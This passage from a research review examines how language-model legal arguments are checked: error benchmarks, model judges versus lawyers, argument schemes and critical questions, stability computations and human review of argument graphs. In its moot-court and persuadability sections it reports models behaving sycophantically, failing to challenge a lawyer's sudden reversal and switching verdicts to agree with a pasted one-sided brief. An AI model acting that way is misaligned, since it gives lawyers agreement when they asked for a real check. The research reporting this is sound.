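The benchmark names conceptual confusion and omitted exceptions as faults, but Zhou and colleagues do not report a separate rate for either. They do compare frameworks on all doctrinal errors together. LRAS made these errors 7 to 8 percentage points more often than ReAct, LawThinker and the Plan-and-Execute framework, which were within two points of one another.

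The rates in the table also overstate how often agents fail on ordinary legal questions. For questions with a fixed answer, which make up more than half of the benchmark, the researchers kept only those that six other models, most of them small, got wrong on all 24 attempts.

False alarms can also inflate the "at least one" figures. Suppose fifteen types of error apply to a question and the judge wrongly flags each 5% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, 54% of perfect answers would receive at least one flag. False alarms affect the last column less. Three experts agreed with 86.9% of the judge's decisions, so even if every disagreement were a false alarm, disagreements would account for only about half of the errors found.

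More troubling, 68% of the correct responses to questions with a fixed answer still contained a substantive error, and 37% contained a process error. The substantive error rate ranged from 61% for GPT-5.4 with ReAct to 78% for Qwen3.5-9B with LawThinker. These substantive errors should include no omitted exceptions, because the judge may flag an omitted exception only when the final answer is wrong. The benchmark therefore can't detect an argument that reaches the right result while ignoring an exception that could defeat it later.

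Some errors tended to occur together. An answer that confused the rank of legal sources, for example by applying a local regulation over a national statute, was about seven times as likely as the average answer to confuse doctrinal positions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the two errors have a common cause, but the judge may have flagged the same passage as both.

### How far model judges agree with lawyers

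The judge's 86.9% agreement with the experts is lower than the experts' 95% agreement with one another. Most types of error are absent from most answers, so a judge that never flagged an error would still agree with the experts much of the time.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested model judges more thoroughly, using German law exams. A solution to such an exam has to state the rule, define its conditions, apply each condition to the facts and draw a conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini graded solutions out of 100 using a reference answer. For 45 of them, three lawyers or advanced students also graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it.

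| | Written by people, some with AI help | Written by models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 30 | 15 |
| Correlation with the average human grade | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average difference from the human grade | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Agreement on pass or fail (κ) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

(κ is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.)

The human graders often disagreed as well. The highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so it would be unfair to expect a judge to match any one grader exactly. Nagl and colleagues instead tested whether the judge agreed with the other graders about as well as each human grader did. It did so for three of the five graders on solutions written by people, which met the test's threshold for replacing a human grader, but for none of them on solutions written by models. The samples are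 small, but all six judges they tried did worse on model-written solutions, the kind that matters for checking language model arguments.

The judge's agreement with the human graders on model-written solutions also fell for two grading criteria, spotting all the issues and knowing the doctrine. A grader needs to spot all the issues to notice an omitted exception, and to know the doctrine to notice confused concepts.

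The judge was much better at comparing systems than at grading single answers. Replacing it with any of the other five judges hardly changed the ranking of the twelve systems. Averages over many answers can be reliable even if a single grade is not, but a lawyer with one brief needs the grade for that brief to be right.

*BenGER* also found a fault close to conceptual confusion. Some solutions, mostly from open-weight models, were methodical and well organised but argued from the wrong legal rules. Unlike *LexAgentHallu*, however, Nagl and colleagues found that correct results with flawed reasoning were rare. The studies probably differ because *LexAgentHallu* counts any error in a correct answer, while *BenGER* gives the reasoning an overall mark. A judge that sees the correct result may also mark the reasoning more generously.

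Agreement between model judges and people can be much lower on real disputes. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPT-5.5 judge's scores correlated at 0.910 with human scores on exam questions, but at only 0.312 with two lawyers' scores on arguments about real Chinese cases. The judge's scores also depended heavily on how the grading criteria were worded. On the same 200 answers about real cases, its average was 76.8 with the first version, 56.3 with a stricter one and 71.3 with the final one, while one lawyer's average was 75.5. The final version's average was close to the lawyer's, but the low correlation shows that the judge and the lawyers still disagreed about which arguments were good.

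### Signals inside the model

If a model confuses two concepts, the confusion might be visible in its internal activations before it appears in the text. Zhang and Ashley, whose study of CATO's factors appeared in the trade-secret example, give some evidence on whether closely related factors can be distinguished in a model's activations.

They used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One well-chosen feature was enough to detect each factor fairly well, but related factors sometimes shared the same feature. In Qwen3-1.7B, "could be reverse-engineered" (F16) and "was reverse-engineered" (F25) shared a feature. In both Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for "obtainable elsewhere" (F24) was also the best for "disclosed in a public forum" (F27).

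The full activations contain more information. A classifier that used them scored passages with a given factor above passages without it at least 99.8% of the time. Only about 3% of the comparison passages for F25 were about F16, so even if all of the classifier's mistakes involved those passages, it still ranked F25 passages above F16 passages more than 90% of the time. The shared feature in Qwen3-1.7B scored only 95% for F25, which it could have reached while failing completely on F16 passages.

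The models' activations differ for "could" and "did", at least in short generated passages. So far this helps little in checking a text, because simple word counts worked nearly as well. A better test would keep the wording nearly constant and change the legal fact, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. Zhang and Ashley leave this to future work.

If internal signals passed such a test, they could help explain an error. Suppose a model reads that a product "could be" reverse-engineered and argues as if the defendant had reverse-engineered it. The activations might show whether the model misread the fact or read it correctly and then reasoned badly. This would help developers more than lawyers, who usually can't inspect the activations of the commercial models they use.

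### Asking whether the law supports each claim

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a check based on the cited law instead of a reference answer. They argue that a legal claim needs *warrant*, meaning that the authority behind it must exist, support the claim, apply to the case, still be current, and have the legal status the argument gives it. A dissenting opinion, for example, does not have the force of a binding precedent.

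The main example is a user who lost a civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs in US federal court and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real and sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A check only for fabricated citations would pass this answer despite the omitted exception.

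To find such errors, a reviewer lists every claim that could affect what the user does and records context such as the jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. The reviewer then labels how well the authority supports each claim. The labels include *direct support*, *partial support* (the source supports only a narrower claim, as the 30-day rule does here), *no address* (the source is on the right topic but doesn't cover the claim) and *out of scope* (the source doesn't apply to the case).

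In the pilot, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote three answers to each of six questions. One stated the usual rule, another was a refusal to help, and the third went only as far as the law supported.

| Type of answer | No fabricated or irrelevant source | Law supports the claims | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Limited to what the law supports | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

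The usual rule was correct only for the user who had sued a private company. The refusals contained no unsupported claims but omitted useful information.

These results show that the labels can separate the three kinds of answer, which is all that Taranukhin and Shwartz claim for them. They wrote the answers themselves to illustrate the differences, so the pilot doesn't show how often real models fail or whether independent reviewers would agree on the labels. The check in the first column is also very easy to pass. One answer gives a 30-day deadline for housing claims without citing any law, and still passes because it contains no fabricated source.

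The test should expose a conflation when an argument cites the law on one concept to support a claim about another. For example, an argument might cite the article on unauthorised agency to deny that Zhang's contract binds the company. The article is real, current and on a closely related topic, but it doesn't govern apparent agency. Similarly, a case on the burden of production doesn't support an argument that the accused has to prove self-defence. In Brack's memo, the statute's treatment of reverse engineering would support the conclusion only if Brack had done some reverse engineering.

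Conflations are harder to catch when the argument cites nothing for the faulty step. The reviewer must infer which authority the argument relies on, and a reviewer who shares the confusion may supply a plausible one. A translator who silently adds a missing rule creates the same risk. A model reviewer may be especially prone to this mistake. Taranukhin and Shwartz want a lawyer to confirm the labels for high-risk claims.

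They estimate that a 250-question benchmark would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, or 30 to 60 minutes per question. This is roughly ten times what *LexAgentHallu* needed, but the work would include checking the claims in three answers to each question. The method also suits new disputes better, because a reviewer can check whether a source supports a claim without first knowing who should win.

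Omitted exceptions remain the harder problem. The reviewer in the appeal example finds the 60-day rule easily because it comes right after the 30-day rule. When an exception is in a different statute or a later case, the cited authority may appear to directly support the argument. Reading it more carefully won't reveal the omission, so the reviewer has to search for law that the argument never mentions.

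## Finding objections that an argument leaves out

The type of an argument is one clue to the law and facts it leaves out, because arguments of the same type tend to fail in the same ways. A party who relies on an expert, for example, may have picked the wrong expert or misread the report. If a program already contains the relevant rules, it can also work out which unknown facts would change the result, and therefore what to ask.

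### Argument schemes and their critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of defeasible argument, called *argument schemes*, and listed *critical questions* for testing each one. Bench-Capon and colleagues explain that researchers in AI and law had earlier used a single diagram by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which has a slot for exceptions that begins with "unless". Walton's questions can help a reviewer find exceptions that might belong in that slot, which the reviewer could otherwise leave empty without noticing.

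The scheme for argument from expert opinion has two premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert in the field that statement A belongs to.
- E asserts A.
- Therefore, presumably, A is true.

In ASPIC+, this is a defeasible rule. The psychiatrist's report on the insane buyer fits it, where E is the psychiatrist and A is "the buyer was insane when she accepted". *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) illustrates the scheme's questions with a doctor's advice about sunscreen. The table adapts these questions to the buyer and adds one from Walton's list, on whether the opinion is based on evidence.

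| Critical question | A damaging answer | Resulting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Is the psychiatrist an expert in this field? | He treats only sleep disorders. | Undermines the first premise |
| What exactly did he write? | Only that she "may have been confused". | Undermines the second premise |
| Is he trustworthy and unbiased? | He is the buyer's brother. | Undercuts the step to the conclusion |
| Does his opinion rest on evidence? | He never examined her. | Undercuts the step to the conclusion |
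| Do other experts agree? | Another psychiatrist found her sane. | Rebuts the conclusion |
| Does his opinion fit the other evidence? | She negotiated a complicated discount that day. | Rebuts the conclusion |

The fourth and fifth answers are objections C and C′ from the original example, so a reviewer who went through the list would have looked for both.

An unanswered question is only a possible attack. It enters the graph once someone has an answer, and the law often determines who has to provide one. A party who presents a witness as an expert normally has to show that the witness is qualified, while an opponent who alleges bias usually needs some evidence of it. In Carneades, whoever encodes the argument can make some questions suspend it as soon as someone asks them and others have no effect until the asker supports them.

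The questions to ask about an argument from precedent are whether a similar case was decided the other way and whether a difference between the cases weakens the precedent. These match the responses in HYPO. For an argument from an established rule, Walton asks whether the rule covers this case, whether another rule overrides it, and whether the case is exceptional. In the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, asking about overriding rules would have prompted a search for the 60-day limit.

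The reviewer has to identify the scheme to know which list to use. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), a review of the field, calls this step important but problematic. Suppose a brief quotes a professor's view that a statute gives the client 30 days. A reviewer who treats this as expert opinion will ask about the professor's qualifications and may never ask whether another rule overrides the statute.

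### How well language models ask such questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri built a dataset to test whether language models can generate critical questions. Its 220 passages come from sources such as US presidential debates, a radio programme about moral issues and an online discussion of airline rules. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled almost 5,000 questions about these passages as *useful*, *unhelpful* or *invalid*. A useful question has an answer that could challenge one of the arguments in the passage, an unhelpful question is valid but unlikely to lead to such a challenge, and an invalid question cannot lead to one. The annotators agreed only moderately (κ = 0.54).

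In one passage, a speaker argues that money left industry in the developed world because industry wasn't profitable enough. A useful question is whether anything else could explain why the money left. The question "Does this argument support Socialist policies?" is invalid because no answer to it would weaken the argument.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this dataset. Thirteen teams took part, and each system had to return three questions about each of 34 passages. Of the winner's 102 questions, 69 (67.6%) were useful, and the runner-up scored 62.7%. Two models with a simple prompt scored 52.9% and 44.1%.

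These scores do not measure how many important objections a system missed. When the goal is to find missing defeaters, the most important question is the one that would defeat the argument, but a system that asks three other useful questions gets full marks without asking it.

In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, the winning team (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) had one model write questions and another select the best three. In preliminary tests with small open models, they varied how prompts used the schemes that the dataset's annotators had assigned to each passage.

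| Prompts for the model writing the questions | Useful questions among those selected |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All of the passage's schemes in one prompt | 56.5% |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% |
| One prompt with schemes and one without, with the questions pooled | 62.4% |

Schemes helped only when the model also wrote questions without them. That gain is uncertain because it amounts to about eleven questions out of 237, and because pooling the questions also gave the second model more to choose from. Other teams also had mixed results. Three of the top four reported that schemes helped, while two other teams dropped them because the gains were too small.

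The first model, a small one from 2024, nearly always included three useful questions among the eight it wrote per passage, so a perfect selector would have scored 93.5%. The second model scored only 59.3% at selecting them, slightly better than the 55.9% achieved by picking at random. Calvo Figueras and Agerri found the same weakness in three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When these models labelled questions without human-labelled examples for comparison, their agreement with people never exceeded a κ of 0.1.

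This suggests giving a lawyer all eight questions instead of letting a model discard five. For one crucial argument, the extra reading takes a minute. But a brief with fifty arguments would produce 400 questions, and a lawyer might well stop reading them carefully.

*Critical Questions Generation* (2024), an earlier paper by Calvo Figueras and Agerri, found that models mostly ask about evidence, whereas questions derived from schemes mostly concern how the premises relate to each other. In the later benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score of eleven models, 56.7%, but it kept asking what evidence supported a claim. Although such questions can expose a weak premise, they would not reveal the buyer's insanity, because the evidence for the offer and the acceptance is good.

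Some of the errors in the competition would be serious in legal work. When a politician referred to a trade agreement without naming it, many systems made up the missing detail. Systems also sometimes asked questions that supported the speaker's position instead of challenging it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

### Grading models on their answers

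Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to the models themselves. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly right answer and graded how well each model defended its decision:

1. The model decides what to do and justifies the decision.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main argument scheme in the justification and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
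3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 grade whether the answers are acceptable and relevant, and whether they give enough reason for the conclusion.

They repeated the last three steps for the reasoning that each model produced before its decision, except for GPT-5.4, whose reasoning is encrypted.

A defence failed if it got the lowest grade on any criterion. Overall, 18.2% of the graded defences failed, but the rate ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3 failed 50.6% of the time, and the other six models failed between 3% and 13% of the time. Nearly all the defences that failed did so because they gave insufficient reasons, and very few because they were irrelevant.

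The two judges agreed on 89.6% of the defences, and people decided the rest. Because most defences pass, much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each judge failed about 18% of the defences, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be roughly 0.65, a decent but less impressive result. Both judges were among the models tested. That overlap probably doesn't explain Claude's poor result, since GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often as Claude did.

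These results are hard to apply to law, mainly because of how the grading treated hedging. Defences with low grades contained more words such as "might" and "could". Models rarely contradicted themselves. More often, they narrowed their claims when questioned, and the grading penalised this whether or not the narrower claim was better, as it often is in law. For example, a model that argues that a contract binds the buyer, and is then asked whether her case is exceptional, should answer that the contract binds her unless she was insane. A low failure rate may therefore mean that a model keeps to its original claim even when it should add an exception.

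The choice of scheme determines which critical questions apply, and that choice can be uncertain. In the same study, the scheme in a model's justification differed from the one in its earlier reasoning on 20% to 42% of the dilemmas, depending on the model. Henselmans and colleagues conclude that models present their decisions differently from how they reached them, but some of the differences may instead come from Claude classifying similar arguments inconsistently.

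### Questions from the Supreme Court

Neither the competition nor the moral dilemmas involved legal arguments, and nobody appears to have published a test that applies questions based on Walton's schemes to them. In the closest legal experiment, *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), models played US Supreme Court justices questioning a lawyer. Real justices question lawyers to find weaknesses in their arguments, often by changing a fact and asking whether the argument would still hold.

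The transcripts came from 62 cases that the court heard in the first half of 2024. In one test, the models received a lawyer's opening statement and had to ask questions about it. GPT-4o extracted the legal issues from the rest of the hearing, and the experiment measured how many of them the models anticipated. This is close to a test for missing objections, because many of the issues would not be in the opening statement.

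The models predicted a high proportion of the issues, but the test was lenient. Each system generated questions for all nine justices three times, so it had 27 attempts per opening statement. The broader of the two measures also counted partial matches. For example, one issue was whether decisions by a tax appeals office are binding or informal. A question about why a taxpayer couldn't appeal part of such a decision counted only on the broader measure. Some of the models may also have been trained on these hearings. However, the test gave no credit for objections that no justice raised.

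The models also asked too few types of questions and were sycophantic. In one set of tests, the lawyer suddenly conceded the case and began arguing for the other side, which a real justice would challenge. A system that fails to challenge such a reversal is unlikely to press a lawyer on an exception the lawyer would rather avoid.

### Which unknown facts could change the conclusion

The Dutch police's system for reports of online trade fraud has the narrower task of selecting which questions are worth asking. It contains rules about fraud and a list of facts that the questions can cover. The selection depends on stability, which came up in the trade-secret example, and on relevance. Odekerken and colleagues define both precisely.

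Let K be the set of facts known so far, and let Q be the set of queryables, which are all the facts that someone could establish, including those in K. A possible future state of knowledge is any consistent set K′ with K ⊆ K′ ⊆ Q.

- A conclusion is *stable* if it has the same status for every such K′.
- A fact q is *relevant* to a conclusion if, for some K′, the conclusion is not yet stable but becomes stable when q joins K′.

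The authors simplify one of the police's rules as follows:

paid ∧ nothing received ∧ long wait ∧ shop not trusted ⇒ fraud

A buyer reports that an item has not arrived after three months but doesn't say whether they paid. The table shows the result of each possible answer, assuming this is the only rule.

| What the system knows | Status of "fraud" | Stable? | Next question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has arrived after a long wait | Unsatisfiable | No | Did you pay? |
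| The buyer also did not pay | Unsatisfiable | Yes | None |
| The buyer also paid | Unsatisfiable | No | Was it a trusted shop? |
| The buyer paid, and the shop was not trusted | Defended | Yes | None |
| The buyer paid, and the shop was trusted | Unsatisfiable | Yes | None |

An ordinary check gives the first two rows the same result, because there is no argument for fraud in either case. But the first buyer may still be a victim, while the second cannot be one under this rule. At the start, payment and the type of shop are relevant, but the item's price is not, because the rule doesn't mention it.

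The method can also show that new information could defeat an argument that currently succeeds. In another example from Odekerken and colleagues, a shop's web address resembles that of a popular shop. The program infers from one rule that the address is a deliberate misspelling, and from another that the shop is therefore deceptive. Nothing attacks this argument, so the conclusion is defended. But under a third rule, a shop is not deceptive if a trustmark organisation has registered it. If the known facts included such a registration, the two arguments would defeat each other and block the conclusion. The program therefore reports that the conclusion is unstable and identifies the shop's registration as a relevant fact.

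Brack's lawyer could use such a list of relevant facts to decide what to investigate first.

The police's simplified version of ASPIC+ treats everything in K as certain, so no argument can attack a premise, which limits its use for finding missing objections. It can represent whether a buyer paid, but not the possibility that a buyer who claims to have paid is lying. Parties to a lawsuit often dispute such facts.

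### How hard the computation is

A program can compute a conclusion's current status quickly, in time that grows polynomially with the number of rules and facts. Stability is harder to compute because the program has to consider combinations of facts that nobody has established yet. Fifteen yes-or-no questions, each answered "yes" or "no" or left open, have 3¹⁵ possible combinations, which is more than 14 million.

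Odekerken and colleagues prove that deciding whether a conclusion is stable is coNP-complete. A single combination of facts that changes the conclusion's status shows that it is unstable, and a program can verify such an example quickly. Showing that a conclusion is stable requires showing that no combination changes its status, and no known method can always do this efficiently.

Deciding relevance is even harder (*NP^NP-complete*). The program has to search for a state of knowledge in which the new fact makes the conclusion stable, and testing each candidate for stability is itself a search.

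These results describe the worst case. On the police's rules, the programs were fast enough to use during a conversation. The table gives average times, counting a statement and its negation separately.

| Task | Number of statements | All rules equally strong | Some rules preferred to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of every statement, police rules | 60 | 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Relevance of one fact, police rules | 60 | 0.2 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
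| Stability of every statement, generated rules | 2,500 | 0.4 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Relevance of one fact, generated rules | 90 | 22 seconds | 74 seconds |

(The last figure excludes two of the 75 problems, which the program did not solve.)

The slowest relevance check on the police's rules took 4.8 seconds, or 13.6 seconds with preferences. The researchers used 43 real rules but generated the combinations of known facts at random instead of taking them from actual complaints. Finding all the relevant facts took longer than checking one, especially when few facts about the case were known, which is when choosing a question matters most.

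Legal rules need preferences, for example to rank a specific law above a general one, so the slower column is the better guide. A program could probably handle a single doctrine about as complex as the police's fraud rules. A large part of a legal code would be too much for the relevance check, which solved only 13 of 75 generated problems with 150 statements within ten minutes.

Checking stability exactly is worth some extra time. An older, approximate method never labeled an unstable conclusion stable, but on the police's rules it wrongly labeled 69 of 1,689 conclusions unstable. A system using that method would have kept asking some people questions whose answers could no longer change the conclusion.

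### Exceptions that are on nobody's list

Suppose a postal strike has delayed every parcel for four months. The buyer paid, nothing arrived, and the shop had no trustmark. The program reports fraud as defended and stable, even though the seller posted the item on time, because neither the list of facts nor the rules include strikes.

Walton's questions are broader. A reviewer who asks whether this case is exceptional may remember the strike. But the same question applies to every case and doesn't indicate what the exception might be, so a reviewer who has never heard of the strike will answer "no".

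Once somebody knows about the strike, an encoder can easily add it to the queryables, along with a rule that a strike is a reason to doubt fraud. The program then includes a question about strikes when the answer could matter. Odekerken and colleagues excluded strict rules from their version partly so that police staff without training in formal argumentation could make such changes themselves.

Critical questions could therefore provide input for a stability check. A language model would suggest possible exceptions, a lawyer would confirm which ones the law recognises, and the program would work out which of them could affect the case. The model would also have less need to choose the best questions, which the models in the competition did badly. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on legal arguments.

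A model may well supply an exception that the people who built the rules did not know, since it was trained on far more law than they have read. The exception comes from the model's training or search results, and someone still has to check that it exists and applies. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose a standard record of an AI system's reasoning that would include possible defeaters and missing evidence. They have not yet tested it, but it could at least show a lawyer which objections the system considered.

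Some exceptions do not exist until a court recognises them, so a list of exceptions cannot include them beforehand. Before the decision in *du Pont v. Christopher*, even a careful reviewer would have found no rule against the flight over the half-built plant.

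## What a checked argument gives a human reviewer

After a program has checked an argument, a lawyer still has to decide whether to rely on it. The obvious way to test whether the check helps is to give lawyers the same arguments with and without it, then count the bad ones they accept and the good ones they reject. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, and *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* lists empirical validation in judicial settings among the field's open problems. The existing evidence comes from one small study of professionals and from experiments in which people checked other kinds of reasoning.

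### Reviewing an argument in GroundWork

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a person and a language model work on the same argument graph. Its nodes follow Toulmin's diagram. The *grounds* are the evidence for a *claim*, and the *warrant* is the rule that makes the grounds relevant to it. *Backing* supports the warrant, and a *qualifier* limits the claim. Toulmin's *rebuttal* can challenge the claim, the grounds or the warrant, so it roughly covers rebutting, undermining and undercutting in ASPIC+.

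GroundWork keeps two graphs. A model extracts the first from the user's documents, and it stays fixed during the analysis. The second is the working argument, over which the person has much more control than the model:

| Action on the working argument | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Add, change or delete nodes and links | Yes | Can only propose |
| Accept a proposed change | Yes | No |
| Mark a node as confirmed, questioned or rejected | Yes | No |
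| Judge whether an item supports or attacks a competing claim | Can overrule the model | Makes the first judgment |

The model therefore can't add a new premise to the working argument, as GPT-5 sometimes did when its proofs failed. It can still add one while extracting the first graph, because it fills in warrants that the documents leave unstated. GroundWork labels these warrants as inferred. In a medical example, the label showed that no source stated results in mice would carry over to patients. A lawyer could use the same label to find unsupported inferences.

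The legal example concerns the 2017 Sutherland Springs shooting. The US Air Force had failed to report the gunman's criminal record to the FBI, and the victims' families claim that this failure caused the deaths. A hypothetical lawyer for the Air Force tests that claim. Most of the evidence the model gathers from six documents supports it, and two items oppose it. When the lawyer sets aside an inspector general's report, half of the support disappears, so she can see how much of the families' argument depends on that report.

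GroundWork has no symbolic engine. It counts the supporting and opposing items, and a language model reassesses the claim when the graph changes. The lawyer can see that two items oppose the claim, but not whether either one defeats it. If the gunman's own decision broke the chain of causation in law, that objection alone would defeat the claim, however many items supported it.

Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to four people from their professional networks: a practising attorney, a business executive, a data analyst and an immunologist. Each session lasted about an hour and combined an interview with a guided demonstration. The researchers did not compare GroundWork with any other tool or measure how many errors anyone caught. Their interview guide includes five statements to rate on a scale, but they report no ratings. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the graph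 helps anyone reject a bad argument.

The attorney correctly noted that GroundWork's graph leaves out how much weight each precedent carries. Its links record only that a ruling supports the claim. A precedent's weight depends on which court decided it and when, so one Supreme Court ruling can outweigh several from lower courts. ASPIC+ can represent this difference with its preference ordering, although someone has to supply the ranking. GroundWork also has limited support for conditional claims, which is a serious gap for law because most legal rules are conditional.

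### How well people read argument graphs

Better evidence on graphs comes from a study of school mathematics. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people each review ten worked solutions, many with a planted error. Each person saw only one format.

| Format | Error detection rate | Average time per solution |
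|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

People who saw the graph also located the faulty step more often than people who saw plain text (85.2% compared with 66.1%). The difference in how long they took was not statistically significant.

The graph itself explains only part of its 12-point improvement. Like the graph, the interactive text showed one step at a time, highlighted the key numbers and summarised the problem, and it produced a 7-point improvement. With about thirty people per format, the 5-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment is also a poor test of false alarms, because nine in ten of the solutions in the pool contained an error.

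*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 204 people on reasoning puzzles, showing them explanations from GPT-5.4 as text or as an argument map. On verbal puzzles, the maps improved *trust calibration*, meaning that people's trust better matched whether the answer was right. The benefit was larger on hard questions and among more analytical people. But people found the maps more demanding and less satisfying than text. On visual puzzles, both results were reversed.

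Legal arguments are verbal and often hard, so this is mildly encouraging for the use of graphs. It also suggests that asking lawyers which format they prefer is a bad way to choose one.

The number of nodes is also a problem. Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues had ten people try an early version, and several complained that there were too many. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five nodes each, or at most twenty in total. Under that limit, a brief with fifty arguments would have to be split up, or the program would have to show only the arguments around a disputed step.

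Neither experiment involved law, and neither showed people a computed status such as "defended" or "out".

### False alarms and undue trust

Several of these checks often raise false alarms. The model reviewer that Bąba and Chudziak tested flagged about a tenth of the correct graphs as wrong, and Z3 missed many valid entailments in the contract experiment.

Even a false alarm rate of one in ten could be a nuisance. Suppose a brief has fifty arguments, two of them faulty, and a checker catches both but also flags a tenth of the sound ones. The lawyer gets about seven warnings, of which five are wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is about language models that audit computer code, cites research in which false alarms often led people to stop using an automated aid. Nobody appears to have measured how many false alarms a lawyer would tolerate from an argument checker.

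The opposite danger is that people trust the aid too much. They may follow its wrong advice, or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. The second mistake is the main worry when an argument is marked as checked. If a translator uses the same symbol for "could reverse-engineer" and "did reverse-engineer", Brack's faulty memo passes, and a lawyer who sees the pass may not look further.

Some research suggests that a "checked" label could make reviewers trust a legal argument too much. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs could trust wrong answers too much when they were shown with helpful-looking visualisations. No study appears to have tested the effect of a "checked" label on a legal argument.

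These findings seem to conflict with the mathematics experiment, where graphs helped. One likely reason is that participants there were asked to find errors and could test each step themselves. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the same is true in law, a specific warning should help more than a verdict of "passed", which gives a lawyer nothing to check. For example, a lawyer can quickly check a warning that no rule leads from "reverse-engineerable" to "proper means".

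A firm could also ask its lawyers to write their own view before they see the program's result. This has reduced over-reliance in experiments. But according to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, such measures have not made people better at relying on an AI system only when they should.

### Using a model as the only checker

Formal checks take work to build and read, so a lawyer might prefer to ask a language model whether an argument is right. But model judges agree with lawyers only moderately, and they can be persuaded. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much the models' decisions depend on who argues the case.

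One study used fifteen appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments covering both sides of every case. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided about 24,000 trials. Each trial presented the facts, the legal question and one argument per side, written by different advocates.

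The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the advocacy made no difference, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. For two advocates who meet n times and win m₁ and m₂ of those trials, a judge's persuadability is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75% of the trials, the value is 0.25, and the maximum is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the values ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the trials on average. In each judge's most unequal pair, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91%.

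The table shows five of the judges. The last two columns come from a separate test in which each judge first decided the case without arguments, then received only an argument for the other side, written by GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's win rate, most unequal pair | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Switched after a one-sided argument | Switched when also shown its first answer |
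|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

(The first three rows use the higher of two reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last three columns.)

A judge should prefer better arguments, so the figures in the first column don't necessarily show a fault. These cases have no agreed right answer to compare the verdicts with, and a low figure isn't always a good sign. GPT-5-nano looks the hardest to sway, but its verdict changed with the order about as often as if it had chosen at random. Suttle and Lillis conclude that some small models resist persuasion only because they can't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

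It is also unclear whether the winning arguments were better by a lawyer's standards. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the judge models consistently did. Legal content did have some effect on which advocate won. When two copies of the same advocate competed and only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

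The effect of order is harder to justify, because the order of arguments has no legal significance. Some of the effect may be random variation. Claude gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it was given no arguments, but repeating each trial with the same arguments in the same order would have been a better comparison.

The one-sided test is the most relevant for someone checking a single brief. Claude switched sides only 11% of the time when it saw the opposing argument in a new conversation, but 55% of the time when the conversation included its own first answer. A lawyer who asked Claude for an opinion and then pasted in the brief might therefore have got agreement instead of a check. GPT-5.1 switched more often in a new conversation, so no single way of asking is safest for every model. Newer models may behave differently.

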